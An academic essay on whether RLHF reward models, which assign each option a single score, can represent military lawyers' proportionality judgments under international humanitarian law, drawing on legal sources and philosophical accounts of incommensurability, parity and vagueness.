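# Can learned reward models represent judgments that human experts treat as incommensurable? The case of proportionality in war

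## The legal rule, the learning method and the question

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Its proportionality rule allows an attack on a lawful target to kill or injure nearby civilians, as long as the civilian harm the attacker expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders apply this rule every day, but many lawyers, officers and philosophers hold that dead civilians and a destroyed ammunition depot have no common measure. Some go further and call certain choices between attacking and holding fire incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better but they are not equally good.

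A reward model is a machine-learning system that developers train on human judgments. It gives each option a single number, and developers use those numbers to train another AI model. This method seems to assume that the considerations behind a judgment can be measured on a common scale. Can a reward model represent what an experienced military lawyer knows about proportionality? The answer depends partly on the wording of the rule.

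### The rule and its terms

States first codified proportionality in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) of the treaty, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" if that loss "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects also count, separately or combined. Article 57 applies the same test at two stages. Those who plan or decide on an attack must refrain from launching one that would fail the test, and the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent only later that it would fail.

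Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that several states at the negotiations, including Romania and Egypt, objected that the proportionality rule would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others found the draft too uncertain and wanted it narrowed or removed. Still others replied that a total ban on incidental harm was unrealistic where military targets and civilians are close together. The negotiators reached agreement only after they tied the rule to the precautions in Article 57.

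Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but the rule applies to them as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude that state practice establishes the rule for both international and non-international conflicts. The details are less settled. At a round table at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, giving a personal view, noted disagreements over how closely the customary duties of precaution match Article 57 (IIHL, 2021).

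The rule depends mainly on four terms, one of which is "incidental". Harm is incidental when it is a by-product of an attack aimed at a military objective. Aiming at civilians falls under a separate and absolute ban, so no military advantage can excuse it. Sari defines incidental harm as the fortuitous and undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective. The legal scholar Luigi Daniele, whose 2024 article Sari was answering, reads the word more narrowly. For Daniele, harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of the attack, and an attack expected to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives is unlawful without any weighing. If Daniele were right, a count would settle many cases before anyone had to compare unlike things. But the treaty already uses the word "excessive" for too much harm, and that word would matter much less under Daniele's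 reading. Sari's reading is more natural, and it still requires the difficult comparison between civilian harm and military advantage.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack must be assessed on the information reasonably available beforehand, not with hindsight. An attack that kills forty people when the planners had good reason to expect no deaths does not break the rule merely because of the toll, and an attack that kills nobody by luck may still break it. According to Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, planners ask whether the attack would cause a given harm and whether they could reasonably foresee it. They then assign the harm a weight and compare it with the weight of the military advantage. Disease counts as injury, and Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is difficult to identify and quantify.

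The word "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages count. The fullest account of how practitioners understand the phrase comes from a two-day meeting that the ICRC and Université Laval held in Quebec in June 2016 with about 20 military, government and academic experts from 16 countries. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, reports their discussion and the background papers. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", and planners should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or that would appear only in the long term. Purely political, economic or psychological gains don't count either. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, also excludes winning the war, because victory would outweigh any amount of civilian harm and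 the rule would then forbid nothing.

Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to assess the military advantage of an attack. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais, chiefly to make the Germans expect the invasion there. A single raid brought little advantage by itself, but the deception as a whole brought a great deal. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared on ratifying the Protocol that they consider the advantage of the attack as a whole, and at least one writer would extend this to the entire military campaign. Two competent officers could therefore agree on every fact about a raid and still disagree about which advantages to count.

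The treaty does not define "excessive", and the delegates seem to have chosen the word fairly casually. One participant in Quebec reported that Professor Kalshoven had proposed it when delegates wanted a word other than "proportionate", and that it stayed in without much discussion. Military manuals illustrate it with easy cases. Bombarding a village because of a single sniper is excessive, but an air strike on an ammunition dump is not, even if a farmer is ploughing the next field. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard. That description seems to fit both examples, but it gives little help with cases between them.

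Article 57(3) of the treaty requires a much easier comparison. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Because the advantage is roughly equal, the attacker only has to rank the targets by harm to civilians, without deciding how much harm the advantage is worth.

An attack can be unlawful under the Protocol without being a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person commits a war crime in an international armed conflict by intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Protocol's test includes neither "clearly" nor "overall". The experts in Quebec agreed that "clearly" matters only for criminal law, and Gillard warns against reading the Statute's limits back into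 the Protocol. A model trained on criminal acquittals as examples of lawful attacks would therefore learn a laxer rule than the one that binds commanders.

### How a reward model is made

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique designed for goals that are hard to specify. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model, a system that produces text, until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and learns from their scores, to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly.

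Suppose the developers want help planning strikes. They show a military lawyer two options and ask which is better, then repeat this with other pairs and other lawyers until they have thousands of choices. The reward model's scores are meaningless at first, but for each pair, training slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the score of the option the lawyer chose and lower the other's. The lawyers never supply a number. Training fits the scores to best predict their choices, usually under a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. After enough pairs, the reward model can score options that no lawyer has seen. Developers need this because the last step uses far more verdicts than a panel of people could give.

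The model gives each option a scalar score, meaning a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the model ranks every pair of options, including pairs that the lawyers would have declined to rank if the form had allowed it.

The scores rank whatever the developers put into the pairs. Developers can pair courses of action, such as striking now and waiting until nightfall, so that the scores rank actions. They can also pair written assessments of the same strike. The scores then rank texts, and the top score could go to one explaining that the case has no clear answer. The worry about single numbers is most serious when the scores rank actions.

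RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Proportionality judgments cannot be checked this way, because even an exact death toll, established afterwards, would not show what the attacker could reasonably have expected or whether that much harm was excessive. The training signal therefore has to come from people's judgments, whatever structure those judgments have.

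### Why proportionality is a hard test

Proportionality assessments seem to give a model something to get right, more clearly than many other judgments that resist measurement, such as which of two poems is better. Armed forces cancel attacks because of these assessments, and officers train for them on scenarios. The experts in Quebec say the training works. By their account, comparing military advantage with civilian harm is not at all intuitive at first, but it becomes more natural with practice and discussion, and officers come to share yardsticks. People evidently learn something from cases, and a reward model learns from cases too, so there is some reason for optimism.

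The same practitioners tend to deny that they have learned a calculation. An Israeli manual that Gisel cites states that no set formula exists and that the matter is one of degree. The US Department of Defense's manual makes a similar point, explaining that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values".

Armies do use numbers, though. Technologically advanced forces estimate likely civilian harm with statistical methods that account for the munition, the location and the time of day. Some use a matrix that grades advantage and harm as low, medium or high, or with figures, and high harm for low advantage immediately counts as excessive. The United States went further and used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". According to the Practical Guide, this ranged from 0 expected civilian deaths to 30 for a target like Osama bin Laden, and the US officially abandoned it in 2018.

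A casualty limit that rises with the importance of the target looks a lot like an exchange rate between lives and military gain. The experts in Quebec described limits of this general kind as triggers that send a decision up to a higher commander, who may still approve the attack. Both descriptions can be true, because a limit that varies with the target builds in a trade-off even if it is only used to determine who must approve the attack. Officers do sometimes put numbers on these things, but the evidence suggests that they do not regard the numbers as settling the matter. The experts described the harm estimate as a tool for one side of the assessment, and many of them thought matrices very useful for supporting a commander's decision but not for replacing it.

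One case from the meeting shows that estimating an attack's effects does not settle whether it is proportionate. The attack would probably kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and two junior commanders. It would also kill around 15 civilians, destroy the house they were all in and damage a nearby school. The expert who raised the case felt that it had no straight answer. Another wondered whether this exposed the law's imprecision. Most thought the law could function while leaving room for commanders to reasonably disagree.

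A developer would also find few public expert judgments to train on. Gillard found the examples in manuals too extreme to show how armed forces interpret the rule, and details of real decisions extremely hard to obtain, since they are often classified. Many forces follow policies stricter than the law, so a refusal to strike may reflect policy rather than the officer's view of what would be excessive. The developer would therefore have to check which rule each judgment applied.

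### Prediction, representation and guidance

To ask whether a reward model can "capture" proportionality is to run three questions together.

An experiment can test whether a model predicts experts' verdicts. Researchers could give the model the al-Baghdadi case, have it predict what share of a panel of officers would approve the attack, and then ask the officers. If the model predicts 50% and half the officers approve, its prediction is exactly right. The model doesn't need to have the officers' reasons, or any reasons, to predict this accurately.

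It is harder to test whether a reward model can represent the structure of the officers' judgment, because an even split can arise in more than one way. On one panel, half the officers may be sure that the attack is lawful and half sure that it is not. On another, every officer may think that the case has no straight answer and have picked one only because they had to choose. A model could predict both panels' answers equally well with the same pair of scores, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell which panel had produced them. The difference matters to a commander, because confident disagreement is a reason to find out what the two camps are relying on, while a shared view that neither option is better might make more argument pointless.

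Success at prediction or representation does not settle whether the score should guide a decision, which is partly a legal and moral question. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must reach their own judgment. A crude score might still be useful for flagging obvious cases, as the matrices do, and even a very faithful one might be unwelcome if it led officers to stop assessing attacks themselves. In RLHF, the score already guides the language model, because the last step of training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly. Any ranking that the reward model imposed on a pair the experts would have left unranked can therefore pass into the finished model's advice.

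## What it means for two options to be incommensurable

An officer who declines to say which of two attacks is better might mean several things, and philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for most of them. The word literally means that two things have no common measure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes how widely its uses have come to differ.

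### Several senses of one word

In the weakest sense, "incommensurable" means only that two options have no common unit of measurement. Someone may find oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast but have no way to say how much better. The ranking is still enough to choose between them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used a stronger definition. He called two options incommensurable when it is false that either is better than the other and also false that they are equal in value, so they cannot even be ranked. Most philosophers have followed this account, as Constantinescu (2011) notes in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*.

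Raz also called such options incomparable, but incommensurable options can still be comparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, distinguishes positive relations from negative ones. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", only rules out a way they could stand. Two options are incomparable when only negative relations hold between them. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, then all incommensurable options are incomparable. Chang thinks there is a fourth positive relation, parity, which can hold between incommensurable options.

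James Griffin used "incommensurable" to describe what he called trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. An officer who held that no military gain could ever justify a civilian death would be treating life as a trump. That officer could easily rank the options and would always hold fire. Griffin also described a milder version, in which one value outranks any further amount of another once there is enough of the other. Options can be ranked in both cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there might even be a precise scale. Some people who call lives and military advantage incommensurable may mean trumping, but that is inconsistent with the proportionality rule, which permits some civilian deaths.

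Finally, some comparisons make no sense. The number five can't have more or less auditory beauty than a Mozart concerto, because numbers have no sound. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. They don't make decisions difficult, since nobody has to choose between them in that respect.

### Options rather than values

People often call values such as liberty and equality, or life and victory, incommensurable, but this is hard to assess until someone names two options that realise those values to some degree. Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, which seems to have no answer, and then invents a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, although they too work in different arts. A superb example of one kind of thing can almost always be ranked above a pitiful example of another. The military manuals' case of a village bombarded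 because of a single sniper seems to allow the same kind of comparison. A difference in kind is therefore not enough to make two options incommensurable.

A comparison also needs a stated respect in which one option is better than the other. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until the speaker says whether he is better at composing, chess or spelling. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration and allows it to be just a list. "Goodness as a career", for example, might stand for salary, interest, colleagues and time for family life. Two options can be incommensurable as careers even though one clearly pays more. Two officers who seem to disagree about an attack may be judging it in different respects, one by the law and the other by their government's stricter policy.

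A sense of loss is weak evidence of incommensurability. Griffin observed that someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer vanilla. Nothing they gained makes up for the chocolate, but they could still clearly rank the options. Similarly, no military gain replaces a dead civilian, and an officer may feel this just as strongly about an attack that was clearly lawful.

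### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options really are incommensurable uses an example from Raz. A person could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Taking goodness as a career as the respect that matters, the argument runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
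3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore, the original legal career is not better than the musical career, not worse than it, and not equally good.

If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other. So if the careers were equal, the pay rise would make the legal career better than the musical one. By premise 3 it does not, so the careers are not equal. Premise 1 rules out the other two relations, so the conclusion follows. The argument is older than Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

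The improvement has to be small, because a large one could decide the comparison. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) illustrates this by comparing an adventurous career with a secure one whose income can vary. Suppose the secure career is clearly better above $200,000 a year and clearly worse below $60,000, with a zone in between where neither career seems better. If the two careers could be exactly equal, that zone would contain a single salary, because one dollar more or less would make one career better. The small-improvement test checks whether the zone is wider than that.

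Chang also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's judgment about particular careers. It assumes that adding one dollar to a career's salary cannot change that career from worse than a very different one to better. As the salary rises from very low to very high, there must then be some salary at which neither career is better. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar difference would then change the first career from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption.

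The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 3. Both are negative judgments about very different things, and philosophers disagree about what people have noticed when they make them.

### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better and nobody can tell which. Unlike ignorance of how many people are in a building, this ignorance would remain after all the ordinary facts were known. Someone who can't tell which of two careers is better usually won't be able to tell after a small pay rise either. They would then accept premises 1 and 3 because they mistook their uncertainty for a fact about the careers. Chang calls this a simple but powerful objection, and writes that no defender of incomparability had adequately answered it.

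Chang answers with an example in which you taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of, since the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the first drink is already fading by the time you taste the second. Chang replied that the example could use two dresses hanging side by side instead.

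A sceptic could accept all this and still blame ignorance for every case that matters, since nobody has the same authority over which career is better or which policy is more just. Chang therefore imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea, on the talent shown in their writings. The committee reads everything, argues at length, consults experts around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang takes this as positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. That inference seems a little hasty, because the committee would reach the same verdict if one candidate were better by a margin too small to detect.

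Chang is more persuasive when she asks why careful people would make this mistake so systematically. Anyone who appeals to ignorance has to explain where these people go wrong. Ignorance could still explain the cases of careers and attacks, but it is unlikely to explain every case, because the same pattern appears in choices between coffee and tea.

### Vagueness

Broome thinks "better than" is vague in much the same way as "bald". No particular number of hairs separates bald men from everyone else, and for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Similarly, how good a career is depends on several things, and nothing fixes exactly how much each counts. Raz held that within the zone it is false that the secure career is better, whereas Broome thinks it is neither true nor false.

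Broome's main argument relies on his collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. To support this, he supposes that each new suburb of Canberra must be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye. If the claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, while the opposite claim is not false, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe were the greater Australian.

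If Raz is right about the middle of the zone, the collapsing principle rules out blurred edges. At a salary within a blurred upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure career is better. By the principle, the secure career would then be better, so that salary would not be in the blur after all. There would have to be an exact salary at which "the secure career is better" switches from false to true, and nobody could ever find it. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that the whole zone is vague. He admits that his own view also requires a sharp change at the edge, from neither true nor false to true, but defends it as the lesser evil.

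Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a counterexample to the collapsing principle in *The case for comparability*. Workers are soldering a bronze crown to a bronze statue, and halfway through the job it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is definitely false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle then implies that the statue is heavier, although this was supposed to be indeterminate. The same reasoning implies that the statue is lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. The Canberra example does not rescue the principle, since Exe could have the stronger claim to a suburb without definitely being the greater Australian.

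Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker principle to avoid counterexamples of this type. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability without a collapsing principle. This approach seems more promising because it relies only on the vagueness of evaluative words, which almost everyone accepts.

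Chang thinks that hard comparisons are not cases of vagueness, because people may settle a borderline case arbitrarily but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is borderline. Either of them could flip a coin, and if they put Herbert in different piles they have no real disagreement. But if they had to say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness, a coin flip would be out of place, and if they gave different answers they would still have something to argue about.

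This shows that the cases feel different, but it may not rule out that "better" is vague. Few would deny that "excessive" is vague, yet a judge would not flip a coin to decide whether a borderline number of deaths was excessive. Dorr and colleagues make a similar point about "good career". The phrase is clearly vague, but disagreements about how good a career must be to count as a good one seem no less substantive than disagreements about which career is better.

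If the gap is due to vagueness, Broome analyses it with a common theory on which a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Making "better" precise here means choosing exact weights for income, adventure and so on. The legal career is better under some weights and the musical one under others, so neither "law is better" nor "music is better" is true. But Broome thinks every acceptable set of weights ranks the two careers somehow, so it is true that one of them is better or they are equally good, though there is no truth about which. Broome considers this idea closely related to the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to rank social arrangements by a range of weights and count one as better only if it ranks higher under all of them.

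### Whether "better" allows gaps

Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome and argue that no comparative in ordinary language allows incommensurability. Part of their evidence is that people infer that Kyle's paper is better from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". If the papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false, so the inference should sound risky. But it sounds safe, as do similar inferences about who danced more beautifully or whom Sue admires more.

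Their other main argument tries to show that the small-improvement argument undermines itself. The small-improvement argument requires two musical careers, ten dollars a year apart, that are both incommensurable with the same legal career. If there is one such pair, there should be others at every level, from splendid musical careers to miserable ones. Somewhere in that range, one pair consists of a good musical career and one that is not good. Some legal career is supposed to be incommensurable with both. If that legal career is good, it must be better than the musical career that is not good. If it is not good, it must be worse than the good musical career. Either way, it is not incommensurable with both.

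Anyone who believes in gaps therefore has to make one of two odd claims. The first is that the gaps disappear exactly where careers stop being good, again where they stop being very good, and so on for every such line. The second is that a good career is not always better than one that isn't good. The second claim might be acceptable for careers that differ greatly and fall just either side of the line, but it still sounds wrong. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparable objects.

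Dorr and colleagues compare saying that neither career is better and that they aren't equal with saying "he's not bald, but he's not not bald", which people say of borderline cases without meaning to contradict themselves. In both remarks, "not" seems to mean "not definitely". They also suspect that the small-improvement argument would rule out ordinary claims of equality. If the chair of a hiring committee said that two candidates had equally good CVs, a pedant could object that one more class taught would have improved the first CV without making it better than the second, so the CVs can't have been equal. The chair would rightly be annoyed, because "equally good" often just means close enough for present purposes.

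That last point matters to anyone who uses the test on real people, who may call two options equal when they mean only roughly equal. The argument about language is a less decisive guide to hard choices. Dorr and colleagues agree that "better" is vague, so on their view either one career is better or the two are equal, but there may be no definite answer as to which. Someone choosing between the careers is then in much the same position as if neither were better and they were not equal.

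### Parity and imprecise equality

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the options to be incomparable. People who knew only the relations "better" and "worse" would call two equally good things incomparable, because they had overlooked equality. Chang thinks that we have overlooked a relation too, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

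Chang's "chaining argument" for parity again uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was more creative than the other and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ending with Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because Mozart is better. Chang adds the principle that, between two very different things, a small change in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the three familiar relations holds between them, some other relation must hold.

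Chang acknowledges that the principle does not hold everywhere. Suppose that your well-being and mine cannot be weighed against each other, so that one state is better than another only if it is better for one of us and worse for neither. If each state is a pair of numbers, with yours first, then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Raising your well-being by one point in the second state makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made incomparable states comparable, and reversing it would make them incomparable again. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where the relevant respects can be balanced against each other. Where they can't be, there may be real incomparability, and Chang would decide case by case. This limit matters for proportionality because it is disputed whether civilian harm and military advantage can be balanced.

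Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". It has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that comparability does not come in degrees, so two things either have it or don't, but was not sure that this reply was decisive. The objection looks serious because the same reasoning fails in other cases. It seems just as plausible that a tiny improvement can't stop a sculptor from being less creative than Mozart. But repeating that step from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo would imply that Michelangelo was less creative than Mozart, which Chang denies. The step's plausibility is therefore not enough reason to accept it for comparability.

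Derek Parfit had a similar idea earlier. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is no better and no worse than the Novelist. The Second Poet has a slight edge over the First, but we can't conclude from this that the Second Poet also beats the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal, and later imprecisely equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that this was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", not vagueness or ignorance.

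It is hard to say exactly how this differs from parity. Chang reads Parfit as keeping the three familiar relations and allowing each to be precise or rough, whereas parity is meant to be a separate relation that is not rough. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also argues that parity cannot be modelled by giving each option an interval of value instead of a single number. If that is right, replacing a score with a range would not be enough to represent parity.

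### Preferences that reason permits

Parity can seem mysterious because Chang argues for it mostly by ruling out the alternatives. Wlodek Rabinowicz's more concrete account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains value through the preferences that a reasonable person may have. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone is rationally required to be indifferent between them, and they are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

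This fits the lawyer and the clarinettist. A person can rationally prefer either law or music. Everyone must prefer the better-paid legal career to the original one, but someone can still prefer music to both without making a mistake, so the pay rise does not settle the choice. On this account, two people can prefer different careers without either being wrong. Most of the experts in Quebec wanted to leave commanders similar room for reasonable disagreement. Actual disagreement would not prove that options are on a par, however, because some of the people who disagree may have preferences that are not rationally permissible.

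The account also allows for more relations between two options. A person might prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. At least one of these four responses must be rationally permissible, and any combination of them may be, which gives fifteen possible relations. The options are incomparable if the only permissible response is to have none of these attitudes. Rabinowicz presents the fifteen as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some out.

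Dorr and colleagues object to one of these combinations, in which reason permits either preferring the first option or being indifferent, but nothing else. On Rabinowicz's account, the first option is then at least as good as the second, and the second is not at least as good as the first, but the first is not better. In ordinary English that sounds like a contradiction. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it, and anyone who finds the rest of the account helpful might consider it a fairly minor drawback.

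### Incomparability

Raz thought the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist was simpler, and that no positive relation holds between the two careers. He did not deny that language is vague, but he held that some gaps remain when vagueness is set aside.

Raz also argued that some incommensurability is part of what certain things mean to us. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thought that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objected that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example also seems to show more about what a decent spouse is willing to compare than about whether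 the two can be compared.

Incomparability is least plausible when it is claimed for a whole class of options. Broome argues that one person's good can at least sometimes be weighed against another's. If a piece of good fortune could go either to someone who has plenty and would barely notice it or to someone it would lift out of poverty, it would obviously be better for the poor person to get it. The same reasoning suggests that civilian harm can sometimes be compared with military advantage, though some particular attacks may still be incomparable with holding fire.

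*Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* offers a newer argument that allows for such cases. It argues that an option with a good feature and a bad one may be neither good, bad nor neutral overall. An attack that achieves a military gain and kills civilians has both kinds of feature.

### What becomes of the missing ranking

The small-improvement test can show that someone does not treat two options as equal, but it can't show why, because a person could give the same answers whichever explanation is right. Vagueness is probably the best default explanation, because it requires the fewest assumptions. It is less clear whether vagueness accounts for people who feel sure, after long thought, that neither option is better. Parity fits those people more naturally.

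If the explanation is ignorance, there is a ranking, but it is hidden. More thought or better judges might reveal it, and a single score for each option could be correct even if nobody could confirm it. If the explanation is vagueness, the ranking is indeterminate, so further study would not find it, and a score would reflect one acceptable set of weights among many. If the options are on a par, or imprecisely equal, then that is the true answer, and an expert who says that neither is better has fully answered the question. If Raz is right, there is no ranking, and any score that puts one option above the other is made up.

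## Whether civilian harm and military advantage can be compared

Critics have objected since the treaty negotiations that nobody can make the comparison that the proportionality rule requires. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, traces the objection to positions that Poland and Syria took while states were drafting Additional Protocol I. Stated as an argument, it runs:

1. An attack is excessive only if the expected civilian harm outweighs the military advantage.
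2. One thing can outweigh another only if the two have a common measure.
3. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure.
4. Therefore, no attack is excessive.

Hardly any lawyer accepts the conclusion, which would leave the rule with nothing to forbid. Yet many seem to accept premise 3. Noll found this pattern in works on targeting by several leading writers. Michael Schmitt, for example, says that fighters find proportionality the hardest rule to apply because it sets dissimilar values against each other, and then discusses in detail how to apply it. Noll describes this as a move from agnosticism to allegiance. Unless these lawyers are contradicting themselves, one of the premises must be wrong.

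The legal scholar Samuel Estreicher rejects premise 1. On his reading, the rule only forbids more force than a concrete and direct military objective requires, so nobody has to find an exchange value between lives and military advantage. Noll objects that any number of civilian deaths would then be lawful, as long as the attacker could not achieve the objective without them. Estreicher's rule would permit shelling a whole village if that were the only way to kill one sniper. The word "excessive" would also add very little on this reading, because the law already contains a separate duty to minimise incidental harm.

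### A common unit or a common question

The US Department of Defense's manual supports premise 3 less than it may seem to. In the full passage, which Gisel quotes, the judgment "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis" because it involves "unlike quantities and values". This leaves open whether an officer can compare the two sides without numbers. A committee's 2000 report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal had already used the phrase "unlike quantities and values". The committee thought commanders might differ in close cases but would generally agree on whether harm was clearly disproportionate.

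Justice Antonin Scalia made a bolder claim in a case about trade between U.S. states. In *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc., et al* (1988), the Supreme Court majority applied a balancing test to decide whether a state had interfered too much with that trade. Scalia agreed with the result but rejected the test. According to *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on a later article about balancing, he called the interests on the two sides "incommensurate". He compared weighing them to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

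In 2023, the Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from inhumanely raised pigs. Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted Scalia's comparison of the line and the rock, and argued that judges could not balance animal welfare against the economic interests of pork producers. *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (Dorf on Law, 2023) notes that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined most of the rest of Gorsuch's opinion but not this part. Jordan (2024) replies that incommensurability "says far too much" as a reason to reject the balancing test.

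Scalia's question makes no sense because, as with the number five and the Mozart concerto, there is no respect in which the line could exceed the rock or the rock the line. But a purpose can provide a basis for comparison. Someone anchoring a small boat with a rock on a rope may find that a longer rope partly makes up for a lighter rock, and can then sensibly ask whether the rope is long enough for the rock. Civilian harm and military advantage don't combine to serve a single purpose like this. But unlike Scalia's line and rock, they bear on a single decision, because the harm is a reason against launching the attack and the advantage is meant to be a reason for it.

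The same point helps with Noll's version of the objection. Noll argues that proportionality presupposes a third element to which both sides can be related, just as comparing two weights requires a scale. If civilian loss and military advantage have no such element, the commander is not weighing them and simply has to choose one over the other. But "third element" could mean either a unit, which is needed to determine how many times greater one side is, or a respect in which to compare them, which is enough to rank them. For example, a person can rank oatmeal above cereal as a breakfast without having a unit of breakfast quality.

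If "common measure" means a unit, premise 2 is false, because people often rank things without units. If it means a respect in which things can be compared, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 no longer looks obvious. The argument seems convincing mainly when the phrase means a respect in premise 2 and a unit in premise 3. Hurka makes a related reply in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, where he calls fallacious the common argument that "what cannot be measured precisely cannot be measured at all".

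A court might still have good reasons to refuse to balance interests. In *Fake Incommensurability*, Waldron (1994) agrees with the legal scholar Frederick Schauer that the right procedure for an institution may differ from the one an ideal reasoner would use. Judges might do better with fixed rules than with balancing even if the interests were perfectly comparable. This position is defensible for courts, but it does not support premise 3. It is also less useful to a commander, who cannot leave the decision to a legislature and for whom holding fire is also a choice.

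### Putting the two sides on matching scales

Noll suggests that lawyers may be wrong to relate civilian loss directly to military advantage. In its original Greek sense, an analogy compared two relations. For example, a river begins at its spring much as a line begins at a point, although a spring is nothing like a point. Perhaps civilian loss is related to one thing as military advantage is related to another. The line and the rock could then be compared, since the line might be very long for a line and the rock rather light for a rock.

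Some armies use matrices of this shape. *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (van den Boogaard, 2019) proposes a finer grid that rates both civilian damage and military advantage as marginal, minor, medium, major or massive. In a zone around the grid's diagonal, reasonable commanders may differ without any of them breaking the proportionality rule.

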